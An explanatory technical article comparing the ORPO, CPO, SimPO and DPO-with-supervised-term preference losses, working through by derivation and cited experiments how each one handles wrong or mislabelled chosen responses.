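# ORPO, CPO, SimPO and DPO with a supervised term when the preferred answer is wrong

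## The four losses and the two choices that separate them

ORPO, CPO, SimPO and DPO with a supervised term are four loss functions for preference training, the stage in which a language model learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. A loss function computes a single number from the model's probabilities, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that number. All four losses date from 2024 and are closely related to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023. They differ mainly in two design choices. The first is whether the loss compares the model with a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this training. The second is whether the loss includes a supervised term, which directly raises the probability of the better answer.

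Neither choice looks dangerous when the preferred answer is correct. But people also use preference training on tasks where nobody has a correct answer. The preferred answer may then be wrong too, and a term that raises its probability makes that error more likely.

### Preference pairs and their flaws

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one that a labeller marked as better (the chosen response) and one marked as worse (the rejected response). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic procedure, in which a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks one. The label only compares the two responses, so the chosen response may still be wrong.

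Human labels cost money, so many pairs are now synthetic. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to sample several responses from the model, score each with a reward model (a network that predicts how good a response is), and take the highest scorer as chosen and the lowest as rejected. Five samples per prompt is common. A general-purpose language model can also judge the responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the recipe behind Tülu 3, an openly documented model, several strong models answer 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o grades the answers, at a cost of about $10,000.

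Some methods rank answers without a judge. A model can answer the same maths problem many times and use its most frequent answer as a pseudo-label in place of an answer key. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) makes preference pairs this way and reports a correlation of 0.8 between an answer's share of the vote and its accuracy. That is high, but a popular answer can still be wrong. On MATH, a set of competition problems, only about a quarter of the training problems produced a clear majority. Geng and colleagues rank by model size, an even cruder signal. They take the chosen response from a 3-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family, without comparing the two texts.

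None of these procedures stops when every candidate is wrong, so the best of five wrong answers still goes into the dataset as "chosen". In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use an answer key to sort a model's sampled solutions by whether the final answer matches, and draw the chosen response only from the matching set. They skip the problem if either set is empty. For grade-school maths problems, they also add the human-written solution to the matching set so that it is never empty. All of these steps require an answer key.

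The flawed pairs that result are of several kinds, and it matters a good deal which kind one has.

Sometimes both responses are wrong, but one is less wrong than the other. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) builds datasets of such pairs by sampling answers and discarding the correct ones. One of its tasks is to find the shortest path through a network. If the shortest path has length 5, a path of length 8 is wrong but better than a path of length 11. In another task, a model fills in three blanks, and an answer with two correct blanks is better than an answer with one. The label in these pairs correctly marks the better response as chosen, but the chosen response is still wrong.

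A weak chosen response is one no better than what the model in training already produces. It can still be correct, as when a small model writes a clumsy but correct proof and the larger model in training writes clean ones. Geng and colleagues define the case with a utility $\mu(x,y)$, the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The utility of the chosen response is no higher than the current capability of the model in training, so imitating it hurts or at best does nothing. The larger model might regress, picking up the smaller one's mistakes on questions it used to get right.

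In a mislabelled pair, the rejected response is the better one. Geng and colleagues concede that their size rule mislabels some pairs, because the smaller model occasionally writes the better answer. Yao and colleagues tested how often language models rank two wrong answers correctly, according to a task-specific measure of wrongness. The best accuracy across their four datasets was 70.9%, compared with 50% for guessing, so even the best of those judges mislabelled roughly three pairs in ten. This was despite precautions such as repeating direct comparisons with the answers in swapped order and discarding inconsistent verdicts.

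A pair can have both flaws. One that prefers the path of length 11 to the path of length 8 is mislabelled, and both its answers are wrong. But the flaws affect training differently. Every part of a loss is harmful on a mislabelled pair, whereas on a correctly labelled pair of wrong answers, learning the comparison is useful and learning the chosen response is harmful. The effect of a loss on correctly labelled pairs of wrong answers therefore depends on how much of each it contains.

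### Imitation and comparison: SFT and DPO

In what follows, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one ($w$ for "win", $l$ for "lose"). The probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, produces $y$ in answer to $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A response is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

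Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is plain imitation. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_{w,t}$ is its $t$-th token and $y_{w,<t}$ is the tokens before it. The loss reaches zero only when the model gives the response probability 1. The formula doesn't include the rejected response, so it doesn't distinguish a correct chosen response from a wrong one, or a slight preference from a clear one.

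DPO is built on comparison. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a reward model on the pairs and then trains the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to skip the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and they found some algebra that permits it. For any reward $r(x,y)$, the best model under that penalty has the form

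$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": to make the probabilities add up to 1, one divides the right-hand side by a constant, $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)] + \beta \log Z(x)$. Now assume, with the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice, that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it cancels in the subtraction. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can compute. Write $m_\theta(y)$ for the distance that a response's log-probability has moved since training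 began:

$$m_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[m_\theta(y_w) - m_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

At the first step the two models are identical, so every pair has the same loss, $\log 2$. The loss then falls as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on this relative change, it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, which is called likelihood displacement.

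A loss term that depends only on the gap between the two responses is called a contrastive term. DPO's loss is entirely contrastive.

### The four losses

Pang and colleagues put imitation back in. They were training a model on chains of reasoning, a kind of task on which earlier preference methods had brought little improvement, and they found a supervised term crucial. Their loss, DPO+NLL, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

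The weight $\alpha$ sets how much imitation to mix in, and dividing by $|y_w|$ stops long responses from dominating. Pang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives back DPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the DPO part widens the margin between the two responses, while the added part keeps the chosen text likely in absolute terms. That makes sense when the chosen text has passed a check against an answer key, as it had for Pang and colleagues. People have since used the loss on data with no answer key. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses it to make models less sycophantic, and in one round of training a supervisor model supplies the labels.

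Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) comes from machine translation. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, had two complaints. Imitation caps a translator at the quality of its training data, and even professional-looking human translations contain errors. DPO, meanwhile, has to store and run two models. So they replaced the reference model with a uniform one, which gives every response the same probability. The two reference probabilities in the DPO formula then cancel, and they added a supervised term to what was left:

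$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_w - \ell_l]\big) - \ell_w$$

Here $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the log-probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and the rejected response.

Xu and colleagues also offer a theorem to defend the swap, but it rests on a strong assumption about the reference model. The supervised term has a weight of 1 and, in the published formula, isn't divided by length. By that formula, on a response of 200 tokens it counts for 200 times as much as the supervised term of DPO+NLL with $\alpha = 1$. Although the method starts from a complaint about imitation, it still relies heavily on imitation but changes what the model imitates. For each sentence, Xu and colleagues score a human translation and two machine translations with automatic quality metrics, and keep the highest scorer as the chosen response.

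Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from SFT and asked what it lacks. When they fine-tuned a small model on chosen responses alone, the probability of the rejected responses rose as well, sometimes above that of the chosen ones. Both are fluent answers to the same prompt, after all, and imitation carries no penalty for the wrong one. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds that penalty. It works with a length-averaged likelihood,

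$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right), \qquad \text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Averaging over length makes the odds differ substantially from the probability. If a response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, which is so small that the odds are practically equal to it. The length-averaged likelihood is 0.9, which gives odds of 9 to 1.

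In ORPO, the weight $\lambda$ multiplies the contrastive term, whereas $\alpha$ in DPO+NLL multiplies the supervised one. Hong and colleagues used $\lambda$ values between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models, which gives the supervised term four to ten times the weight of the contrastive term. They chose this deliberately, arguing that a minor penalty on the rejected style is enough.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) goes the other way. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, noticed a mismatch in DPO. Training rewards a response for having gained probability relative to the reference model, but when the finished model writes, only its own probabilities matter. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs. They therefore made that average the thing to optimize:

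$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

$\gamma$ is a target margin, the lead that the chosen response should have over the rejected one. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, one of the settings Meng and colleagues used, the expression inside $\sigma$ stays negative until a typical token of the chosen response is about 1.65 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. Without the margin and the averaging, SimPO is the same as the contrastive term of CPO. Meng and colleagues found that dropping the reference model reduced running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. These reductions are smaller than one might expect from no longer storing a second model.

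### Reference model and supervised term

The two choices sort the losses as follows.

| | No supervised term | Supervised term on the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference model** | DPO | DPO+NLL |
| **No reference model** | SimPO | CPO, ORPO |

Being reference-free and imitating the chosen response are separate properties. ORPO and CPO have both, so not everything they do can be attributed to the missing reference model. SimPO is also reference-free, but it has no supervised term, so only the comparison with the rejected response can raise the probability of the chosen one. DPO+NLL keeps the reference model and also trains the model to imitate the chosen response with a supervised term.

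The two choices coincide because a reference model penalizes large departures from the starting model, and without it something else has to stop the model from drifting into text that nobody would write. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) describes ORPO's supervised term as doing this by holding the model near the training data. Xu and colleagues derive CPO's supervised term from an explicit constraint that the model stay close to the distribution of preferred responses. DPO therefore ties the model to what it was before training, while CPO and ORPO tie it to the chosen responses. This may well be better if the chosen responses are good, but if they are wrong, the term that keeps training stable also ties the model to their errors.

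SimPO has neither anchor. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of large models, and they measured only modest drift from the starting model. They acknowledge that a model could, in principle, reach a low loss and still degenerate.

One objection to the table is that its columns are less distinct than they look. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, point out that ORPO's contrastive term already contains a supervised component. Writing $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the two length-averaged likelihoods, one can expand that term (leaving out $\lambda$) into

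$$-\log p_w - \log(1 - p_l) + \log\big(p_w(1 - p_l) + p_l(1 - p_w)\big)$$

and the first piece is exactly the imitation loss. The algebra is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. The same rearrangement extracts a multiple of $-\log p_w$ from SimPO's loss, or from any loss of this shape, and in each case the last piece cancels it once the chosen response is far enough ahead. A separate supervised term has no such partner. It goes on pushing the chosen response towards probability 1 however far behind the rejected response has fallen, and it's this separate term that the right-hand column records.

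### Where training starts

The losses also differ in the model that training starts from. Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to replace the SFT stage, so it can start from a pre-trained model that has never learned to follow instructions. Gorbatovski and colleagues call such methods one-stage, and call methods that run SFT before preference training two-stage. SimPO is a two-stage method and starts from a fine-tuned model. The other methods often do too. Xu and colleagues applied CPO to a finished translation model, and Pang and colleagues started from the chat version of Llama 2. Meng and colleagues got better results from ORPO when they started it from a fine-tuned model.

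Besides anchoring, the supervised term teaches a base model to answer questions at all, so doubts about the answers aren't enough reason to remove it. A model that already answers well mostly learns the content and style of the chosen response from this term, including its mistakes.

A model can also learn to imitate the chosen responses before it is trained with a loss that has no imitation term. When no fine-tuned model is available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making the reference model by SFT on the chosen responses. Hong and colleagues prepared their DPO baselines this way. If some of those responses are wrong, a model trained with "pure" DPO has imitated them before its first DPO step, and DPO then keeps it close to a reference model that has imitated them too.

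### What counts as copying an error

The question is whether training on wrong chosen responses makes a model repeat their errors more often, and if so, whether the missing reference model or the added supervised term is responsible.

The comparison "than it did before" is needed because the starting rate is often well above zero. If the pairs come from the model's own samples, the model already makes these errors some of the time, and if a vote picked the chosen response, the error was its most common answer. An error from another model may be entirely new to it. A fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model has copied errors, because it may have drifted towards answers that appear in no pair. A model can also score higher overall while repeating particular mistakes it learned from the pairs.

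Finding which choice caused a difference in results requires comparing losses that differ only in that choice. Comparing DPO with DPO+NLL isolates the supervised term, provided both start from the same model. Comparing DPO with the contrastive term of CPO alone isolates the reference model. The most common comparison, DPO with ORPO, changes both choices, along with the length averaging, the use of odds and often the starting model, so a difference between their results isn't enough by itself to identify which choice caused it.

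## One wrong chosen answer, worked through each loss

Suppose a model answers a question with a single token and has only three possible answers. R is right and has probability 0.5, W is wrong and has probability 0.3, and L is worse than W and has probability 0.2. The preference pair has W as the chosen response and L as the rejected one. That label is correct because W is better than L, but R doesn't appear in the data. Ideally the model would learn to avoid L without becoming less likely to answer R.

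The example is small enough to work out by hand what each loss does to R. The results come from derivations rather than from training a model, and they mostly describe the first training step, under simple assumptions about how the model stores its answers.

### The first training step

A language model gives each token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. We assume for now that training can change each of the three logits separately.

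The contrastive term of DPO, SimPO and CPO depends on $\log \pi(W) - \log \pi(L)$. The denominator of the softmax is the same for both answers, so it cancels and leaves $z_W - z_L$. Training therefore pushes W's logit up, pushes L's down by the same amount, and leaves R's alone. In the order R, W, L, the push is

$$c = (0,\ +1,\ -1)$$

The supervised term depends on $\log \pi(W)$ alone, and here the denominator stays. The push on each logit is 1 minus the answer's probability for W, and minus the answer's probability for the other two:

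$$s = (-0.5,\ +0.7,\ -0.2)$$

ORPO's contrastive term compares odds instead of probabilities. In the gradient that Hong and colleagues derive, this divides the push for each response by $1 - P$, where $P$ is that response's likelihood:

$$o = \frac{(-0.5,\ +0.7,\ -0.2)}{0.7} - \frac{(-0.5,\ -0.3,\ +0.8)}{0.8} \approx (-0.09,\ +1.38,\ -1.29)$$

(Hong and colleagues write that these denominators amplify the push when the likelihood is low. Their formula does the opposite, since $1/(1-P)$ is about 1.1 at $P = 0.1$ and 10 at $P = 0.9$.)

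A push on the logits changes an answer's probability by $\pi_i$ times the difference between its own push and the probability-weighted average push. Per unit step, to first order, that gives:

| Term | Change in R | Change in W | Change in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive ($c$) | −0.05 | +0.27 | −0.22 |
| Supervised ($s$) | −0.21 | +0.23 | −0.02 |
| ORPO's odds term ($o$) | −0.10 | +0.38 | −0.28 |

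All three terms make the right answer, R, less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and W's is rising. Under the contrastive term, most of W's gain comes from L, the answer that the pair marks as bad. Under the supervised term, about nine tenths of it comes from R, and L's probability hardly changes.

The contrastive push is the supervised push plus a second push, $(+0.5, +0.3, -0.8)$, which lowers the log-probability of L. On its own, this second push would raise R by 0.16, because probability taken from L goes mostly to the answer that already has the most. This offsets most of the 0.21 that R loses to the supervised push.

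The supervised term lowers R's logit by R's probability per unit step, so when the chosen answer is wrong, it pushes R down hardest on the questions the model was most likely to get right. If the model gave R a probability of 0.9, W 0.06 and L 0.04, the supervised term would raise W's logit relative to R's by 1.84 per unit step, compared with 1.2 in the original example. The contrastive term would raise it by 1 in both cases.

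### From terms to whole losses

Each loss multiplies these pushes by weights. $\Delta$ is W's lead over L, $\log \pi(W) - \log \pi(L)$, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same lead under the reference model. $\rho$ is the ratio of W's odds to L's. Each answer has one token, so dividing by length changes nothing yet. The table uses typical settings: $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO, DPO+NLL and CPO, $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, and $\beta = 2$ with $\gamma = 1$ for SimPO.

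| Loss | Total push on the logits | At the start | R's loss per unit gained by W |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}))\,c$ | $0.05\,c$ | 0.19 |
| SimPO | $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)\,c$ | $1.09\,c$ | 0.19 |
| DPO+NLL | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}))\,c + \alpha\,s$ | $0.05\,c + s$ | 0.86 |
| CPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,c + s$ | $0.05\,c + s$ | 0.86 |
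| ORPO | $\lambda\,o/(1+\rho) + s$ | $0.04\,o + s$ | 0.86 |

The sizes of the pushes aren't comparable between methods, since people tune the learning rate separately for each one. The last column, which doesn't depend on the learning rate, shows that for the same gain in W, the three losses with a supervised term lower R over four times as much as the two without one. The reference model makes no difference here. DPO has one and SimPO doesn't, yet their figures are the same. DPO+NLL and CPO also have the same figures as each other.

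### When the right and wrong answers have something in common

Real models use the same parameters for many answers. Suppose the three tokens stand for whole solutions to a maths problem, where R and W begin with the same correct first step and L goes wrong immediately. We represent this step with an extra parameter added to the logits of both R and W. Training moves this parameter by the sum of the pushes on R and W.

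For the contrastive term, that sum is +1, so the total push on the logits becomes $(+1, +2, -1)$ and R's probability rises by 0.05 per unit step. Although both answers in the pair are wrong, the model learns from them to favor the first step, which helps the right answer. For the supervised term, the sum is only 0.2, so the push becomes $(-0.3, +0.9, -0.2)$ and R's probability still falls by 0.19. ORPO's odds term raises R's probability by about 0.03.

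How much imitation can one mix in before R stops gaining? At the start of training, DPO's weight is $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so the contrastive term raises R by $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ per unit step. The supervised term lowers R by $0.19\alpha$. The two cancel at

$$\alpha = \frac{0.0025}{0.19} \approx 0.013$$

This is about a twentieth of 0.25, the smallest value Pang and colleagues tried. The equivalent calculation for ORPO gives a $\lambda$ of about 18, roughly 70 times the highest value in Hong and colleagues' main models.

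Neither figure can be assumed to hold for real responses, because both change a lot with length. DPO+NLL divides only its supervised term by length, so on a chosen response of 200 tokens, $\alpha = 1$ gives the response's log-probability an extra weight of 0.005. That is below 0.013, so on this crude reading R would gain at first. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more worrying conclusion, calculating that with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the supervised part of the gradient on the chosen response is at least 10 times as large as the DPO part. But it writes the supervised term without dividing by length. With that division, the DPO part starts out 10 times as large as the supervised part on the 200-token response.

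CPO's published formula doesn't divide by length, so length doesn't help it in this way. ORPO averages both terms over length, but its $1 - P$ denominators multiply the contrastive push by ten when the average token has a likelihood of 0.9, so its threshold for $\lambda$ would fall too. A value of $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ means little unless you also know how the code normalises each term.

The +0.05 is also less encouraging than it seems. W has its own parameter as well as the shared one, so the contrastive term keeps raising it relative to R. If the contrastive push continues past the first step, R peaks at about 0.502 and then falls. If the shared parameter moves ten times as fast as the others, R peaks at about 0.56 before falling. The right answer gains while the model is mainly learning what W and R have in common, and loses once it is mainly learning what is specific to W.

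### Shrinking weights and fixed ones

DPO's weight on a pair falls as the chosen response's lead in log-probability over the rejected response grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.05 at the start, about 0.005 once the lead has grown by 30, and about 0.0007 once it has grown by 50. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, point out that this happens regardless of how likely either response is in absolute terms. The contrastive terms of SimPO, CPO and ORPO weaken in a similar way.

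The weight on the supervised term doesn't fade. Cho and colleagues write the combined weight on the chosen response in DPO+NLL as

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big) + \alpha$$

in which the first part goes to zero and the second stays where it is. With $\alpha = 1$ and no division by length, the supervised part is 20 times the contrastive part at the start, and about 1,500 times when the lead has grown by 50. Dividing by 200 tokens only delays this, since the two parts are then equal at a lead of about 30. That is a modest lead for long responses, only 0.15 per token.

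As training goes on, DPO+NLL increasingly resembles plain SFT on the chosen responses. Once the model has learned the preference in a pair, the DPO term contributes almost no gradient for that pair, but the NLL term keeps training the model to produce the wrong chosen answer, W.

Cho and colleagues plot the DPO+NLL loss for a single pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ it behaves much like DPO, and at $\alpha = 10$ it pulls the model far from the reference. At $\alpha = 1$ it favours raising the probability of the chosen response. They call this desirable, which is fair if the chosen response is good, but if that response is wrong, the same loss favours making the wrong answer more likely.

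### Where training ends

The supervised term is minimized only when the model always answers W. The contrastive term approaches zero whenever L becomes vanishingly rare compared with W, whether the model always answers W, answers R 99% of the time and W 1%, or falls somewhere in between.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a general version of this for DPO. They assume that every response has its own parameter and appears in only one pair. The loss is then at its minimum whenever every rejected response has zero probability and every chosen response has a nonzero probability, however small. Nearly all the probability may go to responses that are not in the data. The parameter $\beta$ can slow the approach to such an end point but can't prevent it.

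Guo and colleagues call the problem likelihood underdetermination, because a loss that depends only on the gap between the two responses' probabilities can't determine the absolute level of either. They also give a reason to expect that level to fall. After ordinary training, both responses are far more likely than meaningless text, and further training tends to reduce that advantage. Once the gap between the two responses is large enough, nothing in the loss restores the advantage.

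All of these papers treat the freedom as a defect, which it is when the chosen response is correct. When the chosen response is wrong, the freedom allows the model to answer R instead. Any positive $\alpha$, however small, removes that possibility. In the three-answer example, the only end point for DPO+NLL, CPO and ORPO is a model that always answers W.

But when the answers have separate logits, the contrastive term never changes R's logit and keeps raising W's, so long enough training still ends at W. W overtakes R once W's logit has risen by about 0.51. With $\beta = 0.1$, the sigmoid factor in DPO's weight has by then fallen only from 0.50 to 0.47, so the weight fades far too late to keep R ahead. R can stay ahead if training stops early (SimPO's standard recipe uses one pass through the data), if R shares features with W, or if other pairs in the data favour R.

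### What the reference model changes

The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they affect the strength of a push but not its direction. For example, suppose a pair for a different question is mislabelled, and the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one, which is better, 0.6.

DPO starts every pair with a sigmoid factor of 0.5, because at that point the model and its reference are identical. A reference-free loss with $\beta = 2$ and no margin starts this pair at

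$$\sigma\big(-2 \log(0.1/0.6)\big) = \frac{36}{37} \approx 0.97$$

Had the labels been the right way round, the factor would have been $1/37$, or about 0.03. The reference-free loss thus gives the mislabelled pair 36 times the weight of its correct counterpart, while DPO weights the two equally at the start of training. Meng and colleagues describe SimPO as putting more weight on pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, which is accurate when the labels are right. When a label is wrong and the model's ranking is right, the loss puts more weight on a pair that should be ignored.

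The difference grows as training proceeds. Suppose both losses use $\beta = 2$ and each has trained the model until it assigns the two responses equal probability. The factor for DPO has fallen to 0.03 because the model has already moved far from its reference, while the factor for the reference-free loss is still 0.5.

These results depend on $\beta$ times the gap. At $\beta = 0.1$, which is common in CPO, the reference-free factor for this pair would start at 0.54, close to DPO's. But log-probabilities are summed over tokens, so the gap can be much larger for long responses. If the rejected response's log-probability is higher by 30, the factor is 0.95 even at $\beta = 0.1$.

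*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats the early shrinking of DPO's gradient as a fault, which it calls premature satisfaction. In its example, with $\beta = 1$, the reference model favours the rejected response by 3, and training has cut that to 1. The model still prefers the rejected response, but the factor scaling DPO's gradient is down to 0.12, where a reference-free loss would have 0.73. The paper's proposed loss, HyPO, ignores the reference model only on pairs where it favours the rejected response. The argument assumes that the labels are right. On a mislabelled pair, premature satisfaction limits how strongly DPO pushes the model towards the wrong answer, and HyPO removes that protection.

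In UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference model already trained with SimPO favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. This comparison uses whole-response probabilities, which are usually lower for longer responses, so a long, thorough chosen response can lose to a short, poor one on length alone. A model's disagreement with a label is therefore weak evidence that the label is wrong, and DPO's restraint on these pairs will slow learning from many good pairs as well as bad ones.

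In the earlier, correctly labelled pair of wrong answers, W is at 0.3 and L is at 0.2. DPO gives this pair a starting weight of 0.5, as always. The reference-free loss with $\beta = 2$ and no margin gives it 0.31, because the model already ranks the two correctly. SimPO's margin of 1 would raise that to 0.55. Dropping the reference model therefore shifts weight towards chosen responses that the model considers unlikely compared with the rejected ones, but doesn't in general make a loss copy a wrong chosen response more strongly. An error that the model already makes often gets less weight, while an error that is new to it, from another model or a careless human, gets more.

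### When the chosen answer loses probability

W has gained probability in every calculation so far, but DPO often makes the chosen response less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and worked out much of its mechanism. They prove that it can't happen in a setting like the first version of the three-answer example, with one pair of one-token answers and a fixed internal representation of the prompt. With such a pair, the chosen answer can lose probability only if that representation changes.

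A model represents a prompt as a vector and has another vector for each token. A token's logit is the inner product of its vector and the prompt's, which measures how well the two align. When training moves the prompt's vector, the contrastive term moves it along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Whatever the two tokens have in common cancels out. If they are very similar, the difference may have little to do with the chosen token, and some third token may align with it much better.

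Whether this is good or bad depends on the third token, as a path-finding example shows. Let R, W and L be paths of length 5, 8 and 11, with the same probabilities as before, and suppose the model's only adjustable parameter is its preference for shorter paths. Each unit of this parameter adds 1 to the logit of the shortest path, 0 to the middle one and −1 to the longest. Training the model to prefer W over L increases the parameter. Per unit step, the probability of R rises by 0.35, while that of L falls by 0.26 and that of W, the chosen answer, falls by 0.09. This is likelihood displacement, and it is desirable here because the preference for shorter paths that favors W over L also favors R over W.

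The supervised term does the reverse. The model's average path is already shorter than W, so imitating W reduces the preference for short paths. R falls by about 0.1 and both wrong answers gain, with the longest path gaining the most. This is a small example of the harm from a weak chosen response, and Geng and colleagues prove a more general result for logistic regression.

A case that goes wrong is just as easy to construct. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives one that also uses three answers and a single parameter. The model starts with equal probabilities. Most of the data compares the second-best answer with the worst, and the preferences are drawn from the true rewards, so there is no systematic mislabelling. DPO still raises the probability of the second-best answer, lowers that of the best, and leaves the model with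 a lower average reward than before. Here the step from L to W leads away from R. We can't tell the two cases apart from the pair alone, because the outcome depends on how the model represents an answer that isn't in the data.

Experiments by Razin and colleagues show that real models can behave either way. They trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers such as "Yes" and "No", and repeated each setting with ten prompts. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point. The probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes", which kept the meaning, so Razin and colleagues call this benign. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most, which they call catastrophic. The meaning of refusal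 cancels because "No" and "Never" share it.

The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models solely to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses sampled from the models themselves. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training on these pairs cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

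One score meant to predict which pairs cause displacement uses the model's internal vectors for the two responses, summed over all tokens in each. The score is the inner product of the two sums, minus the squared length of the chosen response's sum. On UltraFeedback, chosen responses lost more probability in groups of pairs with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of characters the two responses shared was not a useful predictor.

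Later papers disagree about the cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links displacement to pairs whose answers the model treats as similar. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to DPO's unnormalised implicit reward and proposes a term that conserves the pair's total probability.

Adding a supervised term is one of the standard fixes. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the term never pushes the chosen response's log-probability down. In their refusal experiment it prevented the drop, although training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusal rates further. The chosen responses in that experiment were mostly refusals, so it was right to keep their probability from falling. If the chosen response is a wrong answer, the term helps keep that answer probable. Guo and colleagues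 object more broadly that adding supervised signals to DPO may compromise the goals of alignment.

Displacement seems especially likely for pairs of wrong answers, since two failed attempts by one model at the same problem will often share most of their reasoning. Displacement helps only if the probability that W loses goes to R. Razin and colleagues observe that few responses to a maths problem are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic when the chosen response is one of them. When the chosen response is wrong, lowering its probability does little harm, but most of the responses that could gain that probability are wrong too.

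Some of the lost probability is likely to go to whatever the model already favours. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) lists this among the side effects of DPO and calls it squeezing, where probability concentrates on high-confidence outputs while both the chosen and the rejected response become less likely. In the three-answer example the model favours R, so squeezing would help. If the model favours a wrong answer instead, a DPO run can lower the probability of a wrong chosen response and still leave the model wrong more often.

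## How the losses compare on ordinary and mislabelled pairs

Results on ordinary preference data, where the chosen response is usually decent, give a baseline for judging how these losses handle wrong chosen responses. If a loss scores poorly even with ordinary data, a poor score after training on wrong chosen responses doesn't show that the model has copied their errors.

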